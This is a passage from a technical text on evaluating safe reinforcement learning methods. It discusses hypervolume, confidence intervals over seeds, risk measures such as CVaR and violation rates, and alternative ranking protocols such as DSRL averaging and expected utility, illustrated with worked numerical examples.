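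Hou and colleagues call their frontier descriptive and claim only that BCPPO's averages are undominated. Their results on the goal task show that this is a weak claim. CPPO, which gives extra weight to costly runs, has lower risk than BCPPO (0.053 against 0.173) and nearly the same return (17.10 against 17.37). CPPO would have dominated BCPPO with a return 0.3 higher, which is far less than the standard error of the difference in return (about 4.1, calculated from their standard deviations). WCSAC is also undominated on this task, even though its return is about zero, because it has the lowest risk.

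The intervals also don't account for the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons and two axes there are 60 intervals, and about three would exclude zero by chance even if all methods were equally good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons and here would mean using 99.9% intervals instead of 95%. Requiring an advantage on both axes already removes many false positives, so the three results may well hold after the correction, but Hou and colleagues did not test this.

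They trained each method at one setting per task, so their data yield one point per method and no sweep.

### An interval for a difference in hypervolume

An evaluator with several seeds per method can use the same resampling idea, called the bootstrap, for hypervolume:

1. Compute one hypervolume per seed for each method.
2. For each method, draw as many seeds as it has, with replacement, and average their hypervolumes.
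3. Record the difference between the two averages.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Suppose method A's five seeds score 210, 235, 245, 250 and 260, and method B's score 145, 150, 180, 215 and 260. The bootstrap interval for the difference between their averages, 240 and 190, runs from roughly 8 to 88, which suggests that A is better. The standard t-distribution interval, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five seeds, runs from about −9 to 109, so either method could be better.

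Bootstrap intervals are too narrow with few seeds because the resamples are drawn only from the observed seeds, as if those covered every possible outcome. If the methods are paired by seed and all the differences between them have the same sign, every resample's average has that sign too, so the interval must exclude zero. When two methods are equally good, this happens a quarter of the time with three seeds, so a nominal 95% interval wrongly shows a difference in at least 25% of comparisons. With five seeds, the rate is still at least 6%.

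*How Much, Then Where* (2026), which compares ways of training language-model agents, used three seeds and acknowledges this as a limitation. It gives more weight to the finding that its method did better in all nine combinations of seed and environment. Its procedure also resamples test items within each seed, because results on items tested with the same trained model all depend on how that training run turned out. Treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

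With the t-distribution, the interval extends about 9 standard deviations on each side of the average for two seeds, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. Tomilin and colleagues likewise found that intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly afterwards, and they chose ten. Ten may still be too few when methods perform similarly. *Position* (2024), a study of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrap intervals often failed with few seeds and estimated that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation.

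Pairing by seed can narrow the interval if a seed affects both methods in the same way, for example by fixing the layout of the arena. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs all its variants on the same 50 seeds and resamples the 50 differences. If the shared seed sets only the initial random numbers, pairing may help little, since the runs soon diverge.

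The bootstrap doesn't work for pooled hypervolume. Every policy in a resample comes from the original pool, so the resample's hypervolume can never exceed the original pool's.

### Showing the spread of whole frontiers

An interval for hypervolume doesn't show where along the frontier the runs differ. A plot of all the frontiers soon becomes unreadable, and *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024) describes such a plot as insufficient for showing how they vary. An attainment surface is clearer, marking the returns that at least a given number of runs reach at each cost limit.

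To draw such a surface, the evaluator finds each run's best return within a given cost limit and sorts these returns from high to low. At least two runs reach the second-highest return, for example, so plotting the second-highest return at each limit gives the surface that at least two runs reach. The three seeds from the start of this section give three surfaces, one for each rank.

| Cost limit | Reached by at least one run | By at least two | By all three |
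|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 7 | none | none |
| 7 to 12 | 9 | 7 | none |
| 12 to 15 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 15 to 17 | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| 17 to 22 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| 22 to 25 | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| Area | 274 | 205 | 127 |

The first area equals the pooled hypervolume. The average of all three areas is 202, the same as the average of the per-seed hypervolumes. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for curves of solution quality against running time. The proof carries over because both averages add up the same areas, one by run and the other by level. The per-seed average therefore summarises all the surfaces, while pooling uses only the best one.

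Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, provides software that draws the median surface with a band between the quartiles. This band shows how much single runs differ, so more seeds make it more accurate but not necessarily narrower. The 95% band that Spoor and colleagues draw around their average frontier instead shows the uncertainty of the average, and it narrows as seeds accumulate. Someone who can do only one training run needs the quartile band. With ten seeds, a cautious user could look at the surface that nine of the ten runs reach.

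### Averages over tasks

Benchmarks usually contain several tasks, and readers want one overall score. Normalised hypervolumes can be averaged across tasks, but the size of each task's box affects how much that task counts. A hypervolume lead of 50 becomes a normalised lead of 0.08 in a box of area 625, but only 0.04 in a box twice as large.

Suppose methods A and B have hypervolumes of 240 and 190 on the first task, where the box between the reference and ideal points has an area of 625. On the second task, they have hypervolumes of 300 and 400. The second task's reference point has a cost of 25 and a return of 0. Its ideal point has a cost of 0 and a return that the evaluator still has to choose.

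| Ideal return, task 2 | Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | 0.384 | 0.300 | 0.342 |
| 40 | B | 0.304 | 0.400 | 0.352 |
| 80 | A | 0.384 | 0.150 | 0.267 |
| 80 | B | 0.304 | 0.200 | 0.252 |

B wins overall with an ideal return of 40, they tie at 50, and A wins at 80. The ideal point therefore determines the overall winner here, even though it can't affect the ranking on either task alone. An evaluator should fix both the ideal point and the reference point before seeing results, and check whether the overall ranking stays the same under other reasonable choices of ideal point.

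*SafeOR-Gym* warns that normalising can shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high reward. If one method's extreme cost sets the scale on a task, the other methods' normalised costs end up nearly equal.

Averaging ranks avoids the boxes. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026), a study of multi-objective optimisation from recorded data, ranks the methods on each task for each seed, then averages the ranks over a family of tasks. But ranks don't measure the size of a lead. A and B would tie here, with one first place each, and would still tie if B's lead on the second task were ten times as large. Adding another method to the comparison can also change a method's average rank.

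*Learning Where to Steer* specifies that the spread reported with an average rank comes from differences between seeds, not tasks. Reports of average hypervolume should make the same distinction. The evaluator computes an interval for the average by resampling seeds within each task and keeping the set of tasks fixed. The interval applies only to those tasks, so even a narrow one gives no assurance about performance on a new task.

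Evaluators should therefore report the results for each task alongside any average, with the boxes and the spread over seeds. In the example, the per-task results would show that A is better on the first task and B on the second, whichever ideal return the evaluator chose.

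## Deciding what the risk axis measures

Most of the frontiers so far plot return against cost averaged over episodes. This average can be low even if a few episodes are disastrous, and the final policy's average leaves out any harm done during training. An evaluator can plot a different measure of risk and compute the hypervolume in the same way, but the ranking of methods may change.

### Five candidates

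Let $C$ be the total cost of one episode. Mean episode cost is the average of $C$. The share of episodes with any violation is the probability that $C$ is above zero.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst given fraction of episodes. Hou and colleagues define it for a confidence level $\alpha$ as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\eta,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}.$$

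With $\alpha = 0.95$, this is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. The best $\eta$ is the cost threshold that separates those episodes from the rest, and the fraction adds the average amount by which their costs exceed it.

The variance of return is the average squared difference between an episode's return and the mean return. It is calculated from returns alone, without a separate cost function, so it mainly suits problems where failures already reduce the return.

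The last candidate is the cost accumulated during training. A method runs a series of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ as it learns. If each one runs for $n$ episodes, then

$$\text{training cost} = n \sum_{i=1}^{K} J_c(\pi_i).$$

Mani and colleagues make keeping this sum low their main aim. Dividing it by the number of training steps gives the cost rate.

### Ten episodes, two policies

Suppose an evaluator runs two policies for ten episodes each. The steady policy has costs of 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. Its return is 10 in half the episodes and 20 in the other half. The erratic policy has no cost in eight episodes, a cost of 20 in one and a cost of 80 in another. Its return is 15 in every episode.

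| Measure | Steady | Erratic | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 10 | 10 | tie |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 11.5 | 50 | steady |
| Episodes with any violation | 100% | 20% | erratic |
| Variance of return | 25 | 0 | erratic |

Both policies have a mean return of 15, so they fall on the same point on the reward-cost plot. The steady policy dominates if the risk axis measures CVaR, but the erratic policy dominates under either of the last two measures. The training cost can't be computed from these episodes.

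The right measure depends on what the user needs to know.

| Measure | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | How much damage will many episodes add up to? |
| CVaR | How bad are the worst episodes? |
| Episodes with any violation | How often does anything go wrong? |
| Variance of return | How predictable is the outcome? |
| Training cost | How much damage will learning cause? |

An evaluator who has saved the return and cost of every episode can change the risk measure without any new training. But they must recompute the frontier from all the policies, because a policy that is dominated on mean cost may be undominated on CVaR.

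### When the mean is acceptable and the tail is not

A limit on mean cost still allows some very bad episodes. If 95% of episodes have zero cost, each of the others can have a cost of 20 times the limit. With the customary limit of 25, that is a cost of 500, or half of a 1,000-step episode spent in hazards.

In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, 18 of the 175 final policies (about 10%) met the limit on mean cost while their CVaR exceeded it. Most combinations of method and task produced no such policies. The cost was designed to produce occasional spikes, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

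The choice of risk measure can also change how methods rank. On the Push task, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a lower mean cost per step than WCSAC (0.435 against 0.608) but a higher CVaR (1.332 against 1.078). With five seeds per method, both differences are about half their standard errors, so this reversal may be noise.

CVaR is also harder to measure than a mean. Hou and colleagues ran each policy for 20 episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode. If a policy has a cost of 500 in 2% of episodes and zero in the rest, its true CVaR at the 95% level is 200. But about 67% of the time, a sample of 20 episodes will include none of the costly ones, and the measured CVaR will be zero. Otherwise it will be 500. Running 400 episodes would let the evaluator average the worst 20, and would still take little compute compared with training.

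Mani and colleagues measure the tail by percentiles of episode cost, such as the 95th, which only the worst 5% of episodes exceed. They found that the original methods and the versions with SHAPO both reduced average cost, but only the SHAPO versions consistently reduced the tail. They show this with the 95th percentile on Ant and the 80th on Walker2d, where the 95th stayed near one.

In these two tasks, each fall is a violation. If an episode ends at the first fall, its cost is either 0 or 1. A method could then cut the share of episodes with a fall from 30% to 6%, and both the 95th percentile of cost and the CVaR over the worst 5% would stay at 1. The share of episodes with a fall would be a better measure. When the tail does matter, the evaluator should fix the percentile or CVaR level before seeing results, for the same reason as the reference point.

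### When any violation is a failure

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive cost limit makes sense for wear or battery use, but that no average number of catastrophic failures is acceptable. They therefore report the two measures behind the earlier comparison with RCPO, safety probability (the share of cost-free episodes) and safe reward:

$$\text{safe reward} = \mathbb{E}\big[R \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C = 0\}\big],$$

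where $R$ is the episode's return and the indicator is 1 for a cost-free episode and 0 otherwise.

Their results on a swimming robot with a speed limit show how safety probability can disagree with mean cost. CUP, a method that corrects each policy update to respect the cost limit, had a mean cost of 0.14, against 0.87 for their own SB-TRPO. But CUP had violations in 10% of episodes and SB-TRPO in only 2%. Dividing mean cost by these shares gives about 1.4 per violating episode for CUP and roughly 44 for SB-TRPO. If one step above the speed limit can break the robot, SB-TRPO is safer. If the damage grows with each step, CUP is. (SB-TRPO's cost varied widely, so the figure of 44 is very rough.)

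Safe reward counts the return of any episode with a violation as 0, so plotting it against safety probability penalises each violation twice. When returns are negative, violations also raise safe reward. On a pushing task, for example, the method CPPO-PID had an average return of −3.4 but a safe reward of −2.7. Plotting ordinary return against the share of episodes with a violation avoids both problems.

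*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) reports a false-safe rate for robots that can decline to start a task that looks unsafe. Its methods learn to predict whether a starting state is safe, and the false-safe rate is the share of states predicted safe from which the robot then breaks the constraint. A method can lower this rate by predicting that very few states are safe, so the paper also reports the share of states each method predicts to be safe.

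### A frontier policy that fails more often

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) provides a case where the true frontier is known. A spacecraft has 25 days to inspect up to four satellites, and travel time usually prevents it from reaching them all. Each satellite has a value between 1 and 4. Some inspections are risky, with an 85% chance of earning 2.5 extra and a 15% chance of losing 8. Abdin measures risk by the variance of total return and counts a mission as lost if that return is negative.

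The learning system predicts the distribution of returns for each possible next target, then picks the target with the highest value of mean return minus a weight times the variance. Because there were so few satellites, Abdin could list every permitted visiting order and compute the exact frontier of mean return against variance over 4,000 test missions. At equal variance, the learned policies earned 94% to 96% of the frontier's mean return.

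| Policy | Mean return | Variance | Missions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, weight 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | 12.9% |
| Learned, weight 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 10.0% |
| Frontier, nearest variance | about 8.2 | 28.3 | 14.2% |
| Learned, weight 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 7.5% |
| Frontier, nearest variance | about 7.1 | 20.5 | 11.6% |

Both frontier policies lost more missions than the learned policies of similar variance. If the risk axis measures the share of lost missions, two learned policies each dominate one of the frontier policies. The learned policy with weight 0 has a higher return and fewer losses than the frontier policy at variance 28.3, and the one with weight 0.1 is better on both measures than the frontier policy at variance 20.5.

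Abdin traces this to two different variances. The frontier uses the variance over all missions pooled together, which has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid \text{mission})\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{mission}]\big),$$

where $Z$ is the total return. The first part comes from luck within a mission, and the second from some missions offering more than others. A policy can reduce the second part by making the average return of rich and poor missions more similar, even if that means gambling in the poor ones. The learned policies penalise the variance predicted from the current state, which comes mostly from risky inspections.

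In a small example, half of all missions are rich and return 10 under either of two policies. In poor missions, the cautious policy always returns 4, while the gambling policy returns 8 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The cautious policy has a mean of 7 and a variance of 9. The gambling policy has a mean of 8.5 and a variance of 6.75, so it dominates the cautious policy on the mean-variance plot. But it has a negative return in 5% of all missions, while the cautious policy never returns less than 4.

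The question of what to pool also arises with training seeds. On a speed-limited running task, Li, Kim and Herbert report a mean cost of 391.7 for the method RAC, with a standard deviation of 536.3 over five seeds. Two of the five runs broke the speed limit at almost every step. The average describes none of the runs well, and someone who trains only once would want to know how often a run fails completely. Evaluators who report CVaR should therefore say whether they took the worst episodes from each run separately or from all runs together.

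### Harm during training

Safety cost during training matters when a robot learns in the real world. Wagner and colleagues leave it out because they assume training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting. Tomilin and colleagues report violations during training separately from the final policy's return and cost, so readers can use whichever applies.

One version counts every unit of cost, as in the sum above. Another counts only the excess over the limit $d$:

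$$\text{excess training cost} = n \sum_{i=1}^{K} \max\big(J_c(\pi_i) - d,\, 0\big).$$

Total cost and total excess cost over a limit can rank methods differently. Suppose one method has a cost of 100 per episode for 1,000 episodes, then 10 per episode for another 9,000. A second method has a cost of 25 in all 10,000 episodes. The first method has the lower total cost, at 190,000 compared with 250,000. With a limit of 25 per episode, the second has the lower excess, at 0 compared with 75,000. The total suits a user who pays for each collision, and the excess suits one who has permission to operate up to the limit.

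A frontier of final return against training cost should also be read differently. On the ordinary plot, a user can run a whole sweep and keep the best policy within the limit. If training itself causes the harm, every run in the sweep adds to that harm, including the discarded ones. A method whose setting can be chosen in advance then has an advantage that the plot doesn't show.

### Mixing averages out the cost but keeps the bad episodes

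Earlier, we filled the gaps in a reward-cost frontier by choosing randomly between two policies before each episode. This works less well for tail risk. Suppose a careful policy has a return of 10 and no cost in every episode, and a reckless one has a return of 20 and a cost of 40.

| Share of reckless episodes | Mean return | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 10.5 | 2 | 20 |
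| 10% | 11 | 4 | 40 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 100% | 20 | 40 | 40 |

A mixture with 25% reckless episodes meets a mean-cost limit of 10, even though each reckless episode costs 40. On a plot of return against CVaR, the reckless policy dominates every mixture with at least 10% reckless episodes, because it has the same CVaR and a higher return.

The share of episodes with any violation behaves like mean cost, since both are averages of a number computed for each episode. The variance of return behaves differently. Each policy here earns the same return in every episode, so its variance is zero, but the mixture with 25% reckless episodes has a variance of 18.75.

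When the risk axis measures CVaR or variance, the evaluator should therefore use the staircase rather than join the points with straight lines. A mixture of policies can still be added as a separate policy if its risk is computed from the combined episodes.

### What the cost signal leaves out

Every measure based on cost depends on what the simulator counts. In Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX benchmark, hitting a solid obstacle, exceeding a speed limit or leaving the permitted area adds a fixed cost per step, however serious the violation, so a light touch adds the same cost per step as a hard crash.

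Suppose one robot strays 1 cm outside its area for 100 steps, and another strays 1 m outside for a single step. A fixed cost of 1 per step outside gives them totals of 100 and 1. A cost of 1 per centimetre per step gives both 100. The worst violation in the episode, which Li, Kim and Herbert use to define safety, is 1 cm for the first robot and 100 cm for the second. The first robot is therefore riskier than the second under the fixed cost, equally risky under the per-centimetre cost, and safer under the worst violation. Which measure is right depends on what lies beyond the boundary.

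A cost function can leave out some harms. In CRAX's pushing task, only contact between the robot and a hazard has a cost, and the block passes through hazards freely. If the block stood for a crate and the hazards for people, a policy could push the crate through them and still look perfectly safe. CVaR wouldn't reveal the problem either, because those episodes would have no cost.

Other tasks add several harms into one number. In CRAX's Pathway task, a walking robot incurs a cost that grows with how far its foot goes into a hazard zone, and another cost for falling. A policy that often grazes the zones and one that occasionally falls can have the same total. An evaluator who records each harm separately can tell these policies apart and still add the costs together later.

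Hou and colleagues use a deliberately artificial cost that combines the squared size of the robot's actions with a penalty whenever the overall magnitude of its observations exceeds 15. They describe it as a stress test and "not a physical hazard model". Their results for 18 policies show that a policy's mean cost can hide a tail of high costs, but not how often a real robot with an acceptable mean cost would have serious accidents.

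### More than two axes

An evaluator who has recorded several risks may want an axis for each. Hypervolume can still be computed with the extra axes, but the score becomes harder to interpret.

Adding a risk axis that overlaps with an existing one gives the shared risk extra weight. Suppose two methods have one policy each, with values scaled so that 0 is the reference and 1 is the ideal. The first scores 0.5 on return and 0.8 on cost, and the second scores 0.9 and 0.5. Their normalised hypervolumes are 0.40 and 0.45, so the second method leads. If the evaluator adds an exact copy of the cost axis, the hypervolumes become 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the first method leads even though the copy adds no new information. Mean cost and CVaR aren't copies, but they often move together, so using both has a milder version of this effect.

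Extra axes also make dominance rarer. In the earlier example of 25 equally good policies with noisy measurements, a third axis raises the average number of undominated policies from 3.8 to about 8.1, so more of them stay on the frontier by luck. Each extra axis also adds a coordinate to the reference point.

For most comparisons, it seems better to keep two axes and draw a separate frontier for each risk measure that matters to users. If users have a firm limit on another risk, the evaluator should apply that limit before looking for dominated policies, for the reason given in the delivery robot example.

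## Checking hypervolume against other ways of ranking

At a reference cost of 25, method A has a larger hypervolume than method B, but a user with a cost limit of 25 can get a return of 22 with B and only 14 with A. The rankings differ because hypervolume averages return over all cost limits up to 25, and a single limit contributes nothing to that average. A user whose limit is fixed at 25 should choose B.

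### The best return within one limit

For a known limit $d$, the evaluator needs only $R^*(d)$, the height of the staircase at that limit. This requires no reference point, ideal point or box. But a small change in the limit can change the winner. At a limit of 19, A earns 14 and B earns 8, but at a limit of 20, B earns 22.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) rank eight methods at a single cost limit per task, 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the others. They disqualify any method whose average cost exceeds the limit and rank the rest by return. Only their own method, FOCAL, and an earlier one, FISOR, qualify on all 26 tasks.

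A method can pass on its average cost even when one of its training runs goes well over the limit. On CarGoal2, a harder goal task with a car-like robot, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 times the limit over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs can't be negative, one run must have ended near 1.9 times the limit and the other two near zero.

A fixed-limit ranking also doesn't show whether the top-ranked method performs well. For the operations research problems in *SafeOR-Gym*, a conventional solver can compute the best possible reward with every constraint enforced. *SafeOR-Gym* counts a result as reasonable if its reward is within 35% of that optimum and its violation is below 25. In three of the eight problems in the main comparison, no algorithm met both criteria, so even the top-ranked algorithm fell short.

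### Three limits, averaged

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) examines how methods cope with a range of limits. Its benchmark, DSRL, supplies recorded episodes for 38 tasks, and methods must learn from these without acting in the simulator. DSRL tests each method at limits of 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and at 10, 20 and 40 on tasks from two other simulators. It uses three seeds per limit and 20 test episodes per seed.

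The protocol rescales return and cost differently:

$$\tilde R = \frac{R - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde C = \frac{C + \epsilon}{d + \epsilon}.$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero when the limit is zero. The evaluator averages both quantities over the three limits. A method counts as safe if its average cost ratio $\tilde C$ is below 1, and the safe method with the highest average return ranks first. Bai and colleagues still followed this protocol in 2026, with five seeds for their own method. They treat further cost reductions among safe methods as secondary.

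Liu and colleagues compare their protocol to measuring the area under a curve. The average return over three limits resembles normalised hypervolume, which averages over a continuous range of limits, but three limits approximate it only coarsely. Suppose an evaluator divides the range from 0 to 25 into three equal parts and tests A and B at the midpoints, which are about 4.2, 12.5 and 20.8. The best returns are 0, 10 and 14 for A and 0, 8 and 22 for B, so B averages 10 and A averages 8. Averaged over the whole range, however, A leads with 9.6 to B's 7.6. With limits of 5, 15 and 25, A would also lead, with 12.7 to B's 10.

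The protocol also handles violations differently from hypervolume. When a policy exceeds its limit, its full return still counts toward the average. The violation appears only in the cost ratio, where a low cost at another limit can offset it.

| Cost limit | X, cost | X, return | Y, cost | Y, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0.60 | 18 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 35 | 0.62 | 36 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 45 | 0.64 | 70 | 0.75 |

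Method X's cost exceeds the tightest limit by 50%, but its average ratio of cost to limit is 0.98, so it counts as safe. Its average return is 0.62, higher than the 0.58 of method Y, which meets every limit. If X's cost at the loosest limit were 60 instead of 45, its average ratio would be 1.04 and it would count as unsafe, even though both costs are well below the limit of 80.

This happens with real methods. Behaviour cloning, which simply imitates the recorded episodes, ignores the limit and so has the same expected cost $C$ at all three. Its average ratio is then

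$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20} + \frac{C}{40} + \frac{C}{80}\right) \approx 0.029\,C,$$

which stays below 1 for any cost up to about 34. On PointGoal1, the level-1 goal task with the simple robot, behaviour cloning has a ratio of 0.95, which corresponds to a cost of about 33. It counts as safe, although it exceeds the tightest limit by more than 60%.

CarGoal1, the easier task with the car-like robot, shows how much the choice of limits matters. In DSRL's original results, behaviour cloning had a ratio of 0.33, and BCQ-Lag, an offline method with a Lagrange multiplier, won with 0.78. At the single limit of 10 that Keswani and colleagues use, the ratios are 1.54 and 2.76, so both methods are disqualified. For behaviour cloning, most of this difference comes from the limits. A ratio of 1.54 at a limit of 10 means a cost of 15.4, which would give a ratio of about 0.45 when averaged over DSRL's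 three limits.

Averaging the ratio again over tasks can mislead in the other direction. In the results of Bai and colleagues, FISOR has an average ratio of 3.81 on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but its ratio is below 1 on 11 of them. The average is high mostly because of four circling tasks with ratios between 10 and 18.

A simple fix is to count a policy's return as zero at any limit it exceeds, much as safe reward does for single episodes. X would then score 0.42 and Y would still score 0.58. This score suits an evaluator who has a few specific limits in mind, and publishing the cost ratio at each limit lets readers check it.

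### A weighted score at every weight

Some users have no firm limit but would accept more cost for enough extra return. For them, *SafeOR-Gym* scores each algorithm by

$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde R - (1-\alpha)\,\tilde C,$$

where $\tilde R$ and $\tilde C$ are return and violation rescaled to run from 0 to 1 on each problem, and $\alpha$ is the weight on return. The benchmark first removes dominated algorithms, then computes the score at 101 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1. The algorithm that wins at the most weights is the best performer on that problem. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier came first on three of the eight problems, more than any other algorithm.

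The score shows how many preferences favour each algorithm. However, it depends on rescaled axes, which can shrink differences in violation, as *SafeOR-Gym* warns.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. One algorithm has a return of 10 and a cost of 10, and another has a return of 20 and a cost of 60. If only these two are compared, rescaling turns both differences into 1, and each algorithm wins at half of the weights. This would be true even if the second algorithm had a cost of 6,000. Now a third algorithm is added, with a return of 10 and a cost of 510. The first algorithm dominates the third, but including the third makes the cost range ten times wider, so the rescaled cost gap between the first two shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The second algorithm then wins at 91 of the 101 weights. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing both scales before seeing the results.

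Counting wins also ignores how large each win is. An algorithm that is slightly better at 60 weights ranks above one that is far better at the other 41.

### Expected utility

Expected utility takes the size of each win into account. The evaluator describes possible users by utility functions, lets each user pick their favourite policy from a method's frontier, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{EU} = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\pi}\; u\big(R(\pi), C(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

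Here $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ are a policy's average return and cost. Normalised hypervolume is the special case in which every user has a firm cost limit and the limits are uniformly distributed. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning usually assume instead that users rank policies by a weighted sum such as $S_\alpha$.

For A and B, this assumption removes A's lead. After dividing returns and costs by 25 and averaging $S_\alpha$ over all weights, A scores 0.1229 and B scores 0.1233. A is better at weights below 0.56 and B at weights above that, so counting the weights at which each method is better would favour A. If users can also leave the robot switched off, with no return and no cost, the averages become 0.16 for A and 0.23 for B. Many users who care mostly about cost would then switch it off, and A's safer policies would matter less.

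Like fixed multipliers, weighted sums can miss parts of a frontier. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) solved a decision problem with four states and two actions for 100 preferences, and weighted sums found only the corners of the frontier. For the same reason, expected utility with weighted sums does not rise when a method adds a policy on or below the line between two others. If A gained a policy with a cost of 10 and a return of 11, its hypervolume would rise by 5 and its expected utility would stay the same, even though users with a cost limit of 12 would benefit.

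Kubo and colleagues also ranked six methods by hypervolume and by expected utility on eight test problems. Their own method, CMDPI, had the best average rank on both measures, but its lead was much clearer on hypervolume. Its average rank was 1.75 on hypervolume, against 3.00 for the runner-up. On expected utility it was 3.12 against 3.38, with 95% intervals of more than half a rank on either side. Reporting only hypervolume would have made CMDPI's advantage look more general than it is.

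### Counts of dominance and gaps in the frontier

Dominance needs no weights or scales, so counting it looks like a neutral check. One common count is the share of a method's policies that the other method dominates:

$$D(X, Y) = \frac{\text{number of } Y\text{'s policies that some policy of } X \text{ dominates}}{\text{number of } Y\text{'s policies}}.$$

A dominates one of B's two policies, the one with a cost of 10 and a return of 8, so $D(A,B)$ is 0.5. B dominates neither of A's, so $D(B,A)$ is 0. A user can see from this comparison which policies they can discard, but not how much worse those policies are. The share also depends on how many policies a method has. Adding eight policies to B with costs between 20 and 25 and returns just above 22 would lower $D(A,B)$ from 0.5 to 0.1.

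A method can also be undominated without being safe enough to use. *SafeOR-Gym* counts the problems on which each algorithm is undominated and those on which it keeps violations within a limit of 25. A version of SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier was undominated on three problems but within the limit on only one. CPO, an older method that builds the constraint into each policy update, was undominated on only one problem but within the limit on four, the second-highest count.

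Other measures describe the gaps between neighbouring policies. The usual one, sparsity, sorts the $n$ policies on a frontier by cost and averages the squared distances between neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\Big[(c_{i+1}-c_i)^2 + (R_{i+1}-R_i)^2\Big].$$

Lower values mean a finer choice of trade-offs. A's frontier scores 100 + 16 = 116, and B's scores 100 + 196 = 296, mainly because B's second policy has a much higher return than its first.

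Sparsity can therefore worsen when a method improves. If A gained a policy with a cost of 24 and a return of 30, its hypervolume would rise by 16, but its sparsity would worsen from 116 to 226.5. A cluster of nearly identical bad policies would have excellent sparsity. In the comparison by Kubo and colleagues, C-MORL had the best average rank on sparsity but tied for second to last on hypervolume. Kubo and colleagues use hypervolume and expected utility as their main measures because sparsity measures how policies are spaced, not whether they dominate others or are useful. An evaluator can still use sparsity to decide where a sweep needs more settings, provided they rescale the axes first.

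### Restricting or weighting the limits

The most direct objection to hypervolume in safe reinforcement learning is that it rewards cost reductions nobody needs. If A's cheaper policy had a cost of 0 instead of 5, A's hypervolume would rise by 50, which equals its lead over B. Yet if every user accepts a cost of 10, this change helps none of them. The objection follows from the idea that reducing cost stops being useful below some level. DSRL's results tables reflect the same idea, marking lower cost as better only until the ratio falls to 1.

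An evaluator can meet the objection without giving up the area. The remedy is to count only limits that someone might set, and to weight them by how likely they are:

$$\mathrm{HV}_w = \int_{0}^{c_{\text{ref}}} w(c)\,\max\big(R^*(c) - R_{\text{ref}},\, 0\big)\, dc, \qquad w(c) \ge 0, \quad \int_{0}^{c_{\text{ref}}} w(c)\,dc = 1 .$$

The function $w$ is the probability density of users' limits, so the score is users' average return above the reference. A uniform $w$ from 0 to the reference cost gives ordinary hypervolume divided by the width of the box. If $w$ is zero below some cost, reducing cost below that level does not raise the score. Putting all the weight on one limit gives the fixed-limit ranking, and splitting it equally among three limits gives the repaired DSRL average, assuming users can pick any of a method's policies.

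| Users' limits | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 25 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Uniform from 10 to 25 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Uniform from 15 to 25 | 14 | 15 |
| All exactly 25 | 14 | 22 |
| Half exactly 25, half uniform from 0 to 25 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| From 5 to 25, each doubling equally likely | 11.3 | 6.5 |

When users' limits are spread uniformly up to 25, A ranks first only if some of those limits are below 10. B ranks first if more than a fifth of users have a limit of exactly 25 and the rest have limits spread uniformly from 0 to 25. The last row spreads the limits evenly on a logarithmic scale, which resembles DSRL's doubling limits and gives tight limits more influence.

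If the weight $w$ is zero over part of the range, improvements there don't raise a method's score, so a method that dominates another may only tie with it. A tie is appropriate when the excluded limits are irrelevant, but not when each unit of cost is a real injury, because lower cost then always matters. The weights also give the evaluator another way to influence the ranking, so they need the same treatment as the reference point. Without evidence about users' limits, a uniform density over a justified range is easier to defend than a detailed curve.

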